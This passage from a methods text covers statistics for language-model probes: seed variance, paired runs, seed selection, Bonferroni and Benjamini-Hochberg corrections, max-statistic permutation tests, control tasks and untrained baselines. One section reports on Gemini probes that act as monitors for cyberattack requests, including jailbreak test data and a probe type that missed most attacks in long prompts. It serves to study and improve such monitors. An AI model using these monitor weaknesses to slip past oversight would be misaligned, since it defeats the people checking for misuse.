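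where $y_i$ is +1 or −1 and $\lambda$ is the strength of the penalty. Suppose two different weight vectors, $w$ and $w'$, both reached the minimum. At the point halfway between them, the first term is no higher than the average of its two values, because it is convex. The penalty is lower than its average by $\lambda\|w-w'\|^2/8$. The halfway point would then have a lower $J$ than the supposed minimum, which is impossible. So there is only one solution, and every run seed leads to it if training continues for long enough.

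This argument fails for a probe with hidden layers (a multilayer perceptron, or MLP, probe). Swapping two of its hidden units changes the weights but not the function they compute, so the probe has many equally good solutions, and averaging the weights of two of them may give a bad probe. Other solutions compute different functions. Attention probes have the same problem because they learn both which tokens to weight heavily and what to read from those tokens. Runs with different seeds can settle on different tokens.

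A linear probe can still depend on its seed if training stops too early. Carmichael (2026), in *Architecture Determines Observability of Transformers*, trained linear probes for 20 epochs to estimate how badly a language model would predict each token. Probes were scored by rank correlation, controlling for the model's own confidence. On Qwen 2.5 14B, four of seven seeds scored near 0.185 and the other three near 0.251, although all seven used the same activations. No seed scored near the reported average of 0.214. The training objective is convex, so the runs most likely had not converged.

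Kramár and colleagues provide a second example in an appendix to their Gemini study, where they trained each kind of probe with 100 seeds on each of 12 public datasets. Picking the seed with the best test AUROC instead of the median seed raised the AUROC of their linear probe by 0.014, the largest gain of any architecture. The linear probe's median AUROC was also only 0.814, compared with 0.944 for logistic regression in earlier work on the same datasets. They attribute this gap to training settings designed for larger probes. Training a linear probe twice with different seeds is an easy way to check for this problem. If the two copies give different predictions, the probe needs more training, and more seeds would only measure how unfinished the training is.

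### Keeping paired runs paired

Researchers comparing two kinds of neural probe often pair the runs by seed, so that both probes see the same batches in the same order. Effects shared by both scores in a pair then cancel in their difference, which makes the comparison more precise.

Boya, Bandaru and colleagues (2026), in *Choosing the Number of Attention Heads from Intrinsic Dimension*, trained small transformers with either 10 or 32 attention heads to classify sentences, pairing the runs by using the same ten seeds for both. In an early version, each run drew its initial weights and then its batch order from a single random number generator. They discovered that the pairing had failed: the 32-head model has more weights, so it used more random numbers before the shuffling started, and the same seed produced a different batch order for each model. They fixed this by giving each run's data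 loader its own seed, checked that the batch orders matched within every pair, and reran all the comparisons.

The same fault can easily occur with probes. A probe on the residual stream has many more inputs than a probe on a single head, so initializing its weights takes more random numbers. Using separate generators for the weights, the batch order and any other random step prevents the problem.

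Even after the repair, pairing helped Boya and colleagues little. Their reported averages and test statistic imply that the ten paired differences on SST-2, a sentiment task, had a standard deviation of about 0.53 points, the same as independent runs with the same spread would give. This agrees with the instability Summers and Dinneen measured, since two networks that start from different weights diverge even if they see the data in the same order. The original fault probably did little harm to the statistical test, but it meant that the paired runs differed in more than the number of heads.

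### Averaging, choosing and combining

The average score over several seeds estimates how well a training method does with a typical seed. Selection doesn't inflate this average, because the researcher doesn't pick a seed. Averaging also helps within a search. If each layer's score is the average of five runs, a layer is less likely to win because of one lucky run. Kramár and colleagues used AlphaEvolve, a system in which a language model repeatedly rewrites a program to improve its score, to search through about 2,500 probe designs. They believe that much of the early improvement came from lucky seeds, and they reduced the problem by scoring each design on several seeds.

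A researcher who wants to build a detector may instead train many seeds and keep the one with the best validation score. This is legitimate if a separate test set supplies the final score. How much it improves the detector depends on how much the seeds differ in true score. Let $V$ be the variance of the measured accuracies across seeds, and $q$ the average share of the $n$ examples that exactly one of two seeds gets right. Part of $V$ comes only from which examples happen to be in the set, and this part is $q/(2n)$. The variance of the true scores is therefore roughly

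$$\tau^2 \approx V - \frac{q}{2n}$$

In Summers and Dinneen's experiment, two runs gave different answers on about 10.7% of the images, so $q$ is at most 0.107. The choice of test images could account for a standard deviation of up to $\sqrt{0.107/20{,}000}$, or 0.23 points, which equals the spread they observed. But $q$ is somewhat lower than 0.107, because two runs can give different answers that are both wrong, so small real differences between runs may remain. Reporting the best of the 100 runs would raise the stated accuracy by about 0.6 points, but the chosen network would hardly be better than the others on new images.

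Combining runs helped much more. When Summers and Dinneen averaged the outputs of two networks, accuracy was 1.8 points higher than the networks' average accuracy. Averaging can reduce errors when runs misclassify different images, even if no run is better than the rest. A monitor made of five probes takes five times as much compute as one, but a probe uses so little compared with the language model that this rarely matters. Including every seed in the ensemble avoids the inflation in validation score that comes from picking the best five seeds.

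When linear probes differ between seeds, averaging their weights gives the same result as averaging their outputs before the sigmoid, so the ensemble is still a single linear probe.

### One hundred seeds for each Gemini probe

In the main Gemini study, from January 2026, Kramár and colleagues measured how much choosing a seed on validation data helps. They trained probes on activations from a middle layer of Gemini 2.5 Flash to recognise requests for help with cyberattacks. They trained each probe architecture with 100 seeds, kept the seed with the lowest validation loss and reported its test loss. Every training step used the whole training set, so the seeds varied the initial weights and not the batch order.

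The loss is a weighted average of error rates. False alarms on ordinary traffic have a weight of 50, missed attacks 5, and false alarms on harmless questions about security 2. Six of the ten architectures gave these test losses:

| Architecture | Median seed | Seed chosen on validation | Best seed on test |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attention over short windows, highest window counts | 0.027 | 0.026 | 0.022 |
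| Attention over the whole prompt | 0.038 | 0.035 | 0.018 |
| MultiMax (highest-scoring token for each probe head) | 0.076 | 0.054 | 0.029 |
| Windowed attention with 20 heads, scored by MultiMax | 0.076 | 0.045 | 0.022 |
| Linear, average over tokens | 0.064 | 0.062 | 0.061 |
| Linear, highest moving average | 0.084 | 0.086 | 0.047 |

Across the ten architectures, the seed with the lowest validation loss had a test loss 0.008 lower on average than the seed with the median validation loss. The median reduction was only 0.003. Two unstable architectures, the third and fourth in the table, account for about 70% of the total reduction, and for the last architecture the chosen seed was slightly worse than the median one.

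Kramár and colleagues compare these gains with the effect of architecture. They report a loss of 0.025 for the best architecture with its median seed and 0.064 for the averaged linear probe. This gap of 0.039 is more than 13 times the median gain from choosing a seed. However, the lowest loss in their list of median seeds is 0.027, which would make the gap 0.037. They conclude that practitioners should prioritize architecture but still train several seeds.

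The advice is sound, but the factor of 13 compares the gap between a good architecture and a weak one with the gap between a good seed and a middling one. Going from the middle of the ten architectures to the best lowers the loss by about 0.011, around three times the median gain from choosing a seed. The linear probe may also have been a poor baseline, because its training settings were designed for larger probes and held it back on the public datasets. On those datasets, the best architecture beat the study's own linear probe by 0.109 AUROC, but AlphaEvolve's designs beat the earlier logistic regression by an average of only 0.031. Choosing the seed with the best test-set score gained 0.011 there, partly through luck.

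### Why the best seed on test stays ahead

For most architectures, the best seed on the test set had a much lower loss than the seed chosen on validation. The difference averaged 0.014, nearly twice the average gain from choosing a seed. Kramár and colleagues suggest that a better mix of validation data might narrow this gap. That might help, but some gap would remain even with perfect validation data.

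Perfect validation data would identify the seed with the highest true score, but another seed could still score higher on the test set by chance. As with the stages in the EEG study, the best test score is never lower than the chosen seed's and is sometimes higher. Suppose 100 seeds all have a true accuracy of 75%, and their errors on 1,000 test examples have a correlation of 0.9. The best test score would then be about 1.1 points above the chosen seed's on average. The best test score therefore reflects both luck and quality, and no selection rule could be expected to reach it.

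The Gemini validation data also contained only short prompts, while the test data included jailbreaks and prompts of up to about a million tokens. The two linear probes in the table suggest that this difference mattered. They use the same kind of trained weights but combine the token scores differently. The seeds perform almost identically when the probe averages over tokens, but when it takes the highest moving average, the best seed has a little over half the loss of the median one. The maximum over a million tokens depends on rare extreme values, and a short validation prompt contains few of them. So some seeds were probably much better on long prompts, and the validation data couldn't show which. Choosing the seed on half of the test examples and scoring it on the other half would show how much of the gap was real.

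### What the Gemini bootstrap leaves out

Kramár and colleagues also estimated how often one architecture would beat another if each were trained with 100 new seeds and only the seed with the lowest validation loss were kept. They used a bootstrap, which redraws seeds from the existing 100, applies the same selection rule and records the chosen seed's test loss. The windowed attention probe beat both linear probes in every bootstrap sample, ordinary attention in more than 99.6% of them and MultiMax in more than 99.9%. It beat AlphaEvolve's design in only 51%, so these results don't show which of the leading architectures is best.

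They describe all three leading methods as significantly better than every baseline, but one comparison with ordinary attention has a frequency of only about 0.91.

These frequencies depend mostly on a few of the 100 seeds for each architecture. If each sample draws 100 seeds with replacement, it includes the seed with the lowest validation loss 63% of the time, and that seed is selected whenever it is included. The second-best seed is selected in 23% of samples and the third-best in 9%, so these three probes account for about 95% of selections. For the error bars in their main chart, Kramár and colleagues reduced this problem by drawing from a smoothed version of the validation and test losses.

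Neither bootstrap resamples the test examples. According to the appendix, the probes' error bars show the variation that another 100 seeds would produce. Gemini, used as a classifier, has no training seeds, so its error bars reflect only the uncertainty from the limited number of test examples. The same chart therefore shows two kinds of uncertainty. Kramár and colleagues explain the difference and argue that seed selection causes more variation than the sampling of their test sets.

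The omission doesn't matter for the largest differences. Ordinary attention missed 88% of the attacks in long prompts and the windowed probe missed 3%, and redrawing the test prompts would not reverse that ranking. For close comparisons, a better bootstrap would redraw both the seeds and the test examples in each round, using the same redrawn examples for both architectures. This requires no further training if the predictions have been stored.

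### Confirming a choice with held-out seeds

A simple way to guard against a lucky seed is to choose the probe using some seeds and report the score from others. Two studies did this differently, and only one changed the examples at every step.

| Study and stage | Seeds | Examples |
|---|---|---|
| Carmichael: short list of layers | One run seed | Validation text |
| Carmichael: choice of layer and reported score | Seven new run seeds | Same validation text |
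| Carmichael: confirmation | Three new run seeds | Test text |
| Rubin and colleagues: choice of settings | Two data seeds | Their passages |
| Rubin and colleagues: score | Third data seed | New passages |

Carmichael first trained a probe at every layer with one seed. He shortlisted the four highest-scoring layers in the lower 80% of the network, plus the overall winner if it lay higher. He then trained probes with seven new seeds at each shortlisted layer and reported the layer with the best average score. The new seeds guard against a layer that made the shortlist through a lucky initialization, but not against one that happens to suit the validation text, which stayed the same. He also used the same seven seeds to choose among the shortlisted layers and to compute the reported score.

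The confirmation stage addresses both problems by training three more seeds and scoring them on test text. Across 12 language models, validation and test scores differed by 4.3% on average. Nine of the 12 scored lower on test, as one would expect if the validation scores were slightly inflated, though chance alone would produce nine or more about 7% of the time. The largest drop was from 0.275 to 0.236, for Qwen 2.5 1.5B. Carmichael attributes it to using three seeds instead of seven, but the text also changed, so either could have caused the drop. Scoring the original seven probes on the test text would separate the two effects.

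He also cites the narrow gap between the top three layers of each model, which score within 0.015 of one another, as evidence that optimism is small. But a narrow gap can also occur when optimism is large. Among 1,024 probes with no signal on 100 examples, the best three would typically score within about 2 points of one another, and each would be about 14 points or more too high. His conclusion is still plausible, because he compared far fewer sites and neighbouring layers make similar errors, but the test scores are better evidence for it.

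Rubin and colleagues disturbed a language model's activations while it read one of nine sentences, and trained a probe to identify which sentence it was. They generated 40 passages from each of three seeds and disturbed every passage at each of the nine positions, giving 360 trials per seed. They chose settings such as the layer to read by average accuracy on two seeds, tested those settings on the third, and repeated this until each seed had been left out once. This works like the outer loop of nested cross-validation, with the seeds as folds. Their probe is a penalised logistic regression, so changing only the training seed would have made almost no difference to the results.

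In one comparison on an untrained 32-billion-parameter model, the layer was the only setting left to choose. Layer 60 was selected in all three rounds, and the held-out accuracy averaged 30.5%, where chance is 11.1%. Because the passages changed, this result isn't due to a layer that suited one set of passages. But every passage draws on the same 100 sentences, so the result might not hold on other text. Rubin and colleagues also warn against treating the three held-out scores as independent experiments, since each seed is used to choose the settings for the other two. Their most prominent result, an accuracy of 98.3% early in training, lacks this protection because they chose its fixed setting after looking at all the results, though selection can't have added much to an accuracy that high.

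### Why more seeds cannot replace more test examples

Suppose a researcher trains $R$ seeds of a neural probe, scores them all on the same $n$ test examples and reports the average accuracy. Let $p$ be the true accuracy of the method, $\tau$ the standard deviation of the seeds' true accuracies, and $\rho$ the correlation between two seeds' errors. The variance of the reported average is

$$\frac{\tau^2}{R} + \frac{p(1-p)}{n}\left(\rho + \frac{1-\rho}{R}\right)$$

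The first term is real variation between seeds, which more seeds average out. Because every seed faces the same easy or hard examples, the second term behaves like the variance from overlapping splits and never falls below $\rho\,p(1-p)/n$. For $p = 0.75$, $\tau$ = 1 point and $\rho = 0.9$, the standard errors in percentage points are:

| Test examples | 1 seed | 5 seeds | 100 seeds |
|---|---|---|---|
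| 150 | 3.7 | 3.4 | 3.4 |
| 600 | 2.0 | 1.8 | 1.7 |
| 6,000 | 1.1 | 0.7 | 0.5 |

With 150 test examples, going from one seed to 100 reduces the error by less than a tenth, while quadrupling the number of examples with a single seed reduces it by almost half. Extra seeds become worthwhile once the test set is large.

Error bars based only on the spread between seeds do not show this limit. In the first row of the table, the measured scores would have a standard deviation of 1.5 points across seeds. Dividing by $\sqrt{100}$ would give a standard error of 0.15 points, less than a twentieth of the true standard error.

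Published intervals of this kind can be very narrow. For a probe on GPT-2, Carmichael gives a 95% interval of 0.2817 to 0.2827 from 20 seeds, and notes that it reflects only variation from the probe's initial weights, with the data held fixed. Boya and colleagues report that their 10-head and 32-head models are equivalent to within one point on SST-2, with p = 0.0005. Their test accounts only for variation across seeds on the same 872 validation sentences. With that many sentences, an accuracy of 82% has a standard error of 1.3 points. Much of this sampling error cancels when the two models are compared, because both classified the same sentences, but the p-value does not account for the rest.

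Scores can also vary little across seeds and still be too low because the training set is small. When Carmichael trained on 150 tokens per input dimension for Qwen 2.5 0.5B, the scores averaged about 0.15, with a standard deviation of only 0.005 across seeds. With 1,000 tokens per dimension, the average rose to 0.248.

### How advice about seeds developed

Researchers in language processing worked out much of this before probes became common as monitors. Reimers and Gurevych (2017) and Crane (2018) urged their colleagues to stop reporting single scores and show the distribution over seeds. Dodge, Gururangan and colleagues (2019), in *Show Your Work*, went further and asked for the expected best validation score as a function of the number of runs. If $B$ runs have validation scores $v_{(1)} \le \dots \le v_{(B)}$, their estimate for the best of $n$ runs is

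$$\sum_{i=1}^{B} v_{(i)}\left[\left(\frac{i}{B}\right)^n - \left(\frac{i-1}{B}\right)^n\right]$$

The bracket is the probability that run $i$ is the best of $n$ runs drawn with replacement. For example, if five seeds score 0.80, 0.81, 0.82, 0.83 and 0.86, the expected best is 0.824 for one run, 0.842 for three and 0.849 for five. Plotting the expected best against the number of runs lets readers compare two methods at the same number of runs, since one method may lead after five runs and the other after fifty. The curve is computed from validation scores, so it includes the optimism from selection and doesn't predict performance on new data.

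In 2020, Dodge and other colleagues fine-tuned BERT, an early language model from Google, 2,100 times on four tasks, varying only the initial weights of the added layer and the data order. Both affected the scores about equally, and the best runs far exceeded earlier published scores for the same model. Those scores came from small validation sets, such as the 408 examples for MRPC, one of the tasks. If 625 equally good runs had a true accuracy of 88% and their errors had a correlation of 0.8, the best run's validation score would be about 2 points above its true accuracy.

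In *Accounting for Variance in Machine Learning Benchmarks*, Bouthillier and colleagues (2021) found that data sampling contributed the most variance of the sources they compared, more than the initial weights. They recommended varying as many sources as possible between runs, including the data split, rather than only the initial weights.

*We need to talk about random seeds* (Bethard, 2022) examines how 85 papers on language processing from 2015 to 2021 used random seeds. Bethard considers three uses safe: choosing the best seed as one would any other setting, building ensembles, and measuring how sensitive a method is to its seed. These accounted for 37 papers. The other 48 (56%) used seeds in ways he calls risky. Half of them fixed a single seed, often for replicability, and the other half compared methods by varying only the seed. The 56% is a rough figure, because he searched only for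 papers that mention random seeds and assigned the categories himself. He expects the real share to be higher, because authors who never mention a seed probably used just one.

His first objection, that a fixed seed tends to understate what a method can do, doesn't apply to a converged logistic regression. It matters more for neural probes, though Kramár and colleagues found a median gain of only 0.003 from trying 100 seeds.

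His second objection is that runs which differ only in their seed cover a small part of the results a method can produce, because they all share the same settings. Boya and colleagues found an example on MRPC. With weak regularisation, their ten paired seeds favoured the 10-head model at p = 0.04. They noticed that the 32-head model was overfitting more, so they changed the dropout and weight decay for both models. The difference then shrank to 0.1 points, with p = 0.74. They changed the settings after seeing the first result, so the second isn't a clean test either, but nothing in the original ten-seed comparison showed that the result depended on the regularisation.

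## Testing whether the best probe beats chance

Averaging over seeds makes a score more stable, but it may not show whether the best probe beats chance. Researchers usually test this with a p-value, the probability that a probe with no signal would score at least as high. Suppose the best of 1,024 heads labels 66 of 100 balanced examples correctly. A single head with no signal, chosen in advance, has a 0.09% chance of getting at least 66 right. But among 1,024 independent heads with no signal, the chance that at least one does so is about 60%.

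The p-value of 0.0009 is wrong because it compares the best head with a typical no-signal head instead of with the best heads from other no-signal searches. If each of $m$ independent tests has a false-alarm rate of $\alpha$, the chance of at least one false alarm is $1-(1-\alpha)^m$. For 32 layers tested at $\alpha = 0.05$, that is 81%.

In 2009, a team demonstrated this problem in brain imaging by putting a dead salmon in an MRI scanner and showing it photographs of people. An analysis that didn't correct for the number of brain locations tested found some that seemed to respond. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) repeats the exercise on a BERT model with random weights, using 300 sentences from film reviews. Several directions in the model's activations correlated with the reviews' sentiment at p < 0.05. The analysis deliberately omits the correction, and according to the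 paper, these correlations would probably not survive one.

### Bonferroni and Benjamini-Hochberg

The Bonferroni correction multiplies each p-value by the number of tests, $m$, which is equivalent to comparing the original p-value with $\alpha/m$. It keeps the family-wise error rate, the probability of at least one false positive among all the tests, at or below $\alpha$. This probability can't exceed the sum of the tests' individual false-positive probabilities, and $m$ tests at $\alpha/m$ add up to $\alpha$. The bound holds however the tests are correlated. With 1,024 heads and 100 examples, a head needs 70 correct answers to pass, compared with 59 for a head chosen in advance.

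Balogh (2026), in *The Anxiety of Influence*, applied a Bonferroni correction when searching GPT-2 small for attention heads that detect whether a word has appeared before. His test measures how strongly each head attends to the earlier word and involves no trained probes, but choosing among heads creates the same problem. Correcting for 144 heads lowers the significance threshold from 0.05 to 0.00035. Four heads passed, with p-values below $10^{-20}$.

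The Benjamini-Hochberg procedure controls the false discovery rate, the expected share of false positives among the results declared significant. The researcher sorts the p-values from smallest to largest, finds the largest $k$ for which

$$p_{(k)} \le \frac{k\,\alpha}{m}$$

and declares the $k$ smallest significant. Suppose five layers have p-values of 0.004, 0.012, 0.021, 0.035 and 0.30. Under Bonferroni each must be below 0.01, so only the first passes. Under Benjamini-Hochberg the limits are 0.01, 0.02, 0.03, 0.04 and 0.05, and four pass.

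Jalal-Kamali applied the Benjamini-Hochberg procedure to 330 comparisons of how six language models behave under pressure, and 124 remained significant. At a false discovery rate of 5%, about six of those would be false. That error rate is acceptable for a list of findings or of heads to study further, but a claim about one winning head needs the stricter Bonferroni guarantee. The Benjamini-Hochberg guarantee also requires the tests to be independent or positively correlated in certain ways.

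### The max-statistic permutation test

Bonferroni is too strict when candidates are correlated, as neighbouring layers are. Westfall and Young described a remedy in their 1993 book *Resampling-Based Multiple Testing*, and Nichols and Holmes explained it to brain-imaging researchers in a 2002 primer. The researcher runs the actual search many times on data with no signal and looks at how well the winners do:

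1. Run the search on the real labels and record the best score.
2. Shuffle the labels, either within or between groups of related examples (explained below), leaving the activations as they are.
3. Rerun the whole search on the shuffled labels, including every site, setting and seed, the stopping rule and the cross-validation.
4. Keep only the best score from this search.
5. Repeat steps 2 to 4 $B$ times.
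6. Count the number $b$ of shuffles whose best score matches or beats the real one, and compute

$$p = \frac{1+b}{1+B}$$

The added 1 counts the real labels as one of the possible orderings. If the labels are unrelated to the activations, the real best score is equally likely to take any rank among the $B+1$ scores, apart from ties. Without the 1, a researcher could report p = 0, which no finite number of shuffles can justify. The smallest possible p-value is 0.048 with 20 shuffles and 0.001 with 1,000. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* points out that the test is valid for any $B$ and that more shuffles only give it finer resolution.

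How to shuffle the labels in step 2 depends on how the examples are related. If every question comes with one correct and one incorrect answer, the researcher swaps labels only within questions. If four wordings of a prompt share one label, the researcher moves labels between whole prompts so that the four wordings still share one. Shuffling the labels of 600 wordings of 150 prompts separately would treat them as 600 independent examples, so the shuffled scores would vary too little and the p-value would be too small.

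Step 3 matters because refitting the probe adds its own variation. Braun (2026), in *Excess Separability*, used simulated data with no signal to compare two tests designed to give at most 5% false positives. The test that kept the fitted probe and resampled only the items had a false positive rate of up to 8.7%, while the one that shuffled the labels and refitted the probe had a rate of 2.0 to 2.5%.

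Recording the best score in step 4 is easy to forget. Jalal-Kamali reran his entire cross-validation on 200 shuffles at each layer, but compared each layer only with its own shuffled scores. From layer 16 up, the real accuracy beat all 200 shuffled scores, so p was 1/201, or about 0.005. A Bonferroni correction for his 20 layers raises this to about 0.10, however strong the signal, because 200 shuffles can't produce a p-value below 1/201. If he had used the same shuffles at every layer and recorded the best score across layers for each shuffle, his peak of 0.866 would almost certainly have beaten all 200 maxima, giving a p-value of about 0.005 that covers the whole search.

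Using the same shuffled labels for all candidates also makes the test account for correlation between them. Two heads with nearly identical activations get nearly identical scores in every shuffle, so together they are hardly more likely to produce the maximum than one head alone, but the Bonferroni correction treats them as two separate tests. If the scores of all 1,024 heads had a correlation of 0.8 under shuffling, the best head would need about 65 correct answers out of 100, instead of the 70 required by Bonferroni. With independent heads, the two methods give nearly the same threshold.

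The candidates' scores should have similar spreads under shuffling. If one candidate's scores are much noisier than the others', it produces most of the maxima and raises the threshold for every candidate. The researcher can prevent this by standardizing each candidate's scores, using their mean and standard deviation across shuffles, before taking the maximum.

A researcher with an untouched test set can use an ordinary p-value to test the chosen probe, without correcting for selection, because the probe is fixed before its test score is known.

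### The cost for 1,024 heads

Five-fold cross-validation of 1,024 heads with a single penalty strength takes 5,120 fits, so 1,000 shuffles take about 5.1 million. At one second per fit, that is 59 days on one processor. The nested search over heads and five penalties described earlier would take about four years for the same number of shuffles.

Ridge regression makes the test much cheaper. It codes the labels as +1 and −1 and fits them by least squares, with a penalty on large weights. With training activations $X$ and labels $y$, the weights are

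$$\hat w = (X^\top X + \lambda I)^{-1}X^\top y$$

and the prediction for a held-out example $x$ is $x^\top \hat w$. This is a weighted sum of the training labels, in which the weights depend only on the activations and the penalty $\lambda$. All the out-of-fold predictions can therefore be written as

$$\hat u = \Pi y$$

where $\Pi$ is a fixed matrix with one row and one column per example, and zeros wherever two examples are in the same fold. Shuffling the labels doesn't change $\Pi$. Multiplying it by the shuffled labels gives exactly the predictions of probes refitted to them.

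Braun timed this on 1,000 items per class with 2,048 activations each. Building the matrix took 6.5 seconds, and 2,000 shuffles took another 2.4 seconds. He estimates that refitting the probes for every shuffle would have taken 1.9 hours. In a search over 1,024 heads with 100 examples, 1,000 shuffles require about ten billion multiplications, which a laptop can do in seconds. To save memory, the researcher can apply one head's matrix to all the shuffles, update each shuffle's best score so far, and discard the matrix before starting the next head.

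The folds and the penalty must not depend on the labels. A researcher who wants to try five penalties can treat each as a separate candidate when taking the maximum. The shortcut for ridge regression doesn't work for logistic regression, because logistic regression's predictions aren't linear in the labels. Braun expects logistic regression to rank layers much as ridge regression does but lists this as something to check. Neural probes with several seeds and early stopping have to be retrained for every shuffle, so a researcher may be able to run only 99 shuffles, which makes the smallest possible p-value 0.01.

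### Opinions of demographic groups inside Mistral-7B

Robbani used the max-statistic test when he searched 1,089 sites in Mistral-7B to see whether groups with similar opinions also have similar activations. Each of his 169 groups combines two attributes, such as Democrats aged 18 to 29. For every two groups of the same type, he measured how much their answers differed in Pew Research Center surveys and how much the model's activations differed after it read a description of each group. A site's score is the rank correlation between these two sets of differences. Because this score is a correlation and not the accuracy of a trained probe, chance is 0 instead of 0.5.

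For each of the six types, he shuffled which survey answers belonged to which group 2,000 times, recomputed the correlation at all 1,024 heads and kept the highest. He shuffled whole groups because each group appears in many comparisons. For example, the 18 groups defined by age and party form 153 pairs. With shuffled data, the best head's correlation averaged 0.21 to 0.32, depending on the type, with a 95th percentile of 0.34 to 0.46. He left out the 65 sites that aren't heads, which probably makes little difference because heads had the highest scores.

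He calculated the held-out ranges below by scoring the chosen head on groups or a prompt wording that he had not used to choose it.

| Attributes | Best head, selected | Held-out | Max-statistic p |
|---|---|---|---|
| Age and party | 0.74 | 0.59–0.63 | < 0.0005 |
| Education and income | 0.68 | 0.58–0.63 | < 0.0005 |
| Religion and party | 0.60 | 0.50–0.52 | < 0.0005 |
| Race and party | 0.61 | 0.41–0.52 | < 0.0005 |
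| Race and ideology | 0.50 | 0.30–0.41 | 0.0025 |
| Race and religion | 0.45 | 0.21–0.32 | 0.0155 |

All six types pass at 0.05, but each p-value corrects only for the choice among heads, not for testing six types. A Bonferroni correction for the six tests raises the p-value for race and religion to 0.093, so that type fails. Under Benjamini-Hochberg, all six pass. Other evidence for race and religion is also weak. Across 200 random halves of the groups, no head won more than 22 times for race and religion, while one head won 87 times for religion and party. When Robbani repeated the search on three versions of a second model, Qwen3-8B, race and religion failed the test on all three, and the other five types always passed.

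Robbani also tested one head, number 16 in layer 11 (counting both from zero), on all six types without choosing a new head for each. He reports that it passes for all six, even after a Bonferroni correction for 1,024 heads. But he used 1,000 shuffles, so no p-value could be below 1/1,001, and the correction multiplies that by 1,024, which gives more than 1. He would have needed at least 20,480 shuffles to get a corrected p-value below 0.05. The thresholds from the max-statistic test offer a better check. In five types the head's correlation was 0.47 or more, above the highest threshold of 0.46. For the sixth, race and religion, it was 0.33, just below the lowest threshold.

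The result of his next experiment depended heavily on how he grouped the data. He replaced the activations of all 32 heads in a layer with those from another group's prompt, and measured whether the model's answers moved towards that group's survey answers. Each type had 240 measurements, from 12 pairs of groups with 20 questions each. To simulate no effect, he flipped the signs of the measurements at random, using the same flips at every layer, and kept the layer with the largest effect. When he flipped each measurement separately, four of the six types had a significant layer, two of them with p = 0.0005. When he flipped all 20 measurements from a pair together, no type had a significant layer, and the lowest p-value was 0.066. The second version is right because measurements from the same pair aren't independent.

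### What a small p-value leaves open

The max-statistic test shows whether the best score is too high to be luck, but it doesn't correct that score for selection bias. For age and party, the p-value was below 0.0005, yet the correlation of 0.74 was 0.11 to 0.15 higher than the held-out values. Researchers who report the p-value should estimate the effect size on data they didn't use to choose the probe.

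The test also doesn't exclude surface cues. Shuffling breaks the link between the labels and everything about the prompts, including their length and wording, so a probe that detects only prompt length will pass if length predicts the label. Jalal-Kamali checked for this by training the same kind of probe on Llama-3.2-1B, a small model that read the same prompts but hadn't written the responses. That probe reached 0.72, compared with 0.866 for the probe on the 70-billion-parameter model that wrote them. Prompt information in the small model's activations therefore doesn't explain the whole result, though he notes that part of the difference may come from the larger model representing the same prompts in more detail.

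In Robbani's prompts, only the words for the attributes differ between groups. A small text encoder's comparisons of these words alone correlated with the survey differences at 0.21 to 0.64. After he controlled for word similarity, his fixed head's correlation for education and income fell from 0.67 to 0.35. For race and religion, the correlation after this control was 0.23 (p = 0.056).

One of Balogh's four heads also turned out not to work as he had reported, despite its tiny p-value. He had reported that it made more errors when a text contained more different words, like a memory filling up. But the texts with more different words were also longer. When he fixed the length at 200 tokens, the head attended to the earlier text every time, whether or not the word had appeared there.

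### Control tasks

A probe may also score well because it has learned the task itself, with little help from the network. Hewitt and Liang proposed a check for this in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks* (2019). For a probe that predicts parts of speech, they gave each word a random label that stays the same wherever the word occurs, so "dog" might always get label 7. These labels carry no linguistic information, so a probe can predict them only by memorising which word has which label. They define a probe's selectivity as its accuracy on the real task minus its accuracy on this control task.

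A permutation test shuffles the labels of individual examples, so nothing a probe learns in training helps on the test examples. Its expected accuracy is at chance, and any higher score is luck. In a control task, words that recur in the test set keep the random labels they had in training, so a probe with enough capacity can score far above chance by memorising them. If a probe scores high on both the real task and the control task, it could have memorised the real task too, but the scores don't show that it did.

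The same idea works for sentence-level probes when examples come in groups. In a dataset with several questions about each person, a researcher could give each person a random label and split the questions at random. High accuracy would show that the probe can recognise people.

### Untrained networks

*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* argues that chance is often the wrong baseline for claims about what a network has learned. A network with random weights still passes on a lot of information about its input that a probe can use. The paper proposes repeating the analysis on many randomly initialised copies of the network and computing the p-value with the same formula, where $b$ counts the copies that match or beat the trained network.

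The paper's first experiment trained probes for sentiment on 1,000 film-review sentences, using BERT and 100 random copies. The trained network beat guessing by a wide margin at every layer, but it wasn't significantly better than the random copies at any layer. For parts of speech, it was significantly better than the copies only at the middle layers. The other layers may still contain the information, because much of it is already in the representations of the individual words and survives random layers.

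In a third experiment, the paper kept the word representations of a small model, Pythia-160M, and randomised only the layers above them. Probes then predicted the latitude and longitude of places from their names. A probe on the word representations alone explained about 45% of the variation. A probe after the random layers explained about 38%, while one after the trained layers did slightly better than the probe on the word representations and clearly better than the one after the random layers. Randomising the word representations too would have tested a different claim, since they contained much of the geographic information. The paper therefore recommends that researchers report which parts they randomised.

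The right baseline depends on the claim. A sentiment monitor only needs a probe that works on new text, whether the information comes from training or from the words. But the claim that BERT learned to represent sentiment in layer 9 requires a trained network that beats untrained ones, and in the EEG study an untrained copy had nearly the same lead. For a claim about the best layer, the trained network's best layer should also be compared with the best layer of each random copy, whereas the paper's tests compare layer by layer.

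Random copies take more compute than shuffled labels because the researcher has to run every copy on all the examples to get new activations. To save compute, the paper suggests rotating the activations at random instead. This gives no useful baseline for a linear probe that reads the rotated activations directly with the usual penalty on squared weights, because the probe can rotate its weights to match and make the same predictions.

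### When the baseline is noisy too

Subtracting a baseline from a score adds the baseline's error to the result. In *Excess Separability*, Braun tried to detect whether a language model saw a benchmark's questions during training. He trained ridge probes at each layer to tell suspect questions from comparison questions, and computed a statistic for how the probes' accuracy changes with depth. Because accuracy can change with depth even when the model has seen neither set, he subtracted a baseline computed in the same way from two parts of the comparison set.

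He tested the method on a model whose developers had deliberately included questions from PIQA, a test of everyday physical reasoning, in its training data either 7 or 50 times. For each case, he used both the full text and a shortened version. The baseline came from one random split of the comparison questions, and the first p-values below are calculated as if it were exact.

| Copies in training | Text | p, baseline treated as exact | Baseline SD / SD of shuffled statistic | p, baseline error included |
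|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | Full | 0.210 | 1.30 | 0.312 |
| 50 | Shortened | 0.080 | 1.56 | 0.221 |
| 7 | Full | 0.0075 | 1.31 | 0.0745 |
| 7 | Shortened | 0.909 | 1.30 | 0.803 |

The p-value of 0.0075 would survive a Bonferroni correction for the four tests, at 0.03. But it was suspicious, because the effect should be stronger with 50 copies than with 7, and the shortened text gave a statistic of the opposite sign. Braun then recomputed the baseline with eight different random splits. The baseline's standard deviation was 1.30 to 1.56 times that of the shuffled statistic, so the baseline correction was noisier than the distribution he was using to judge the result.

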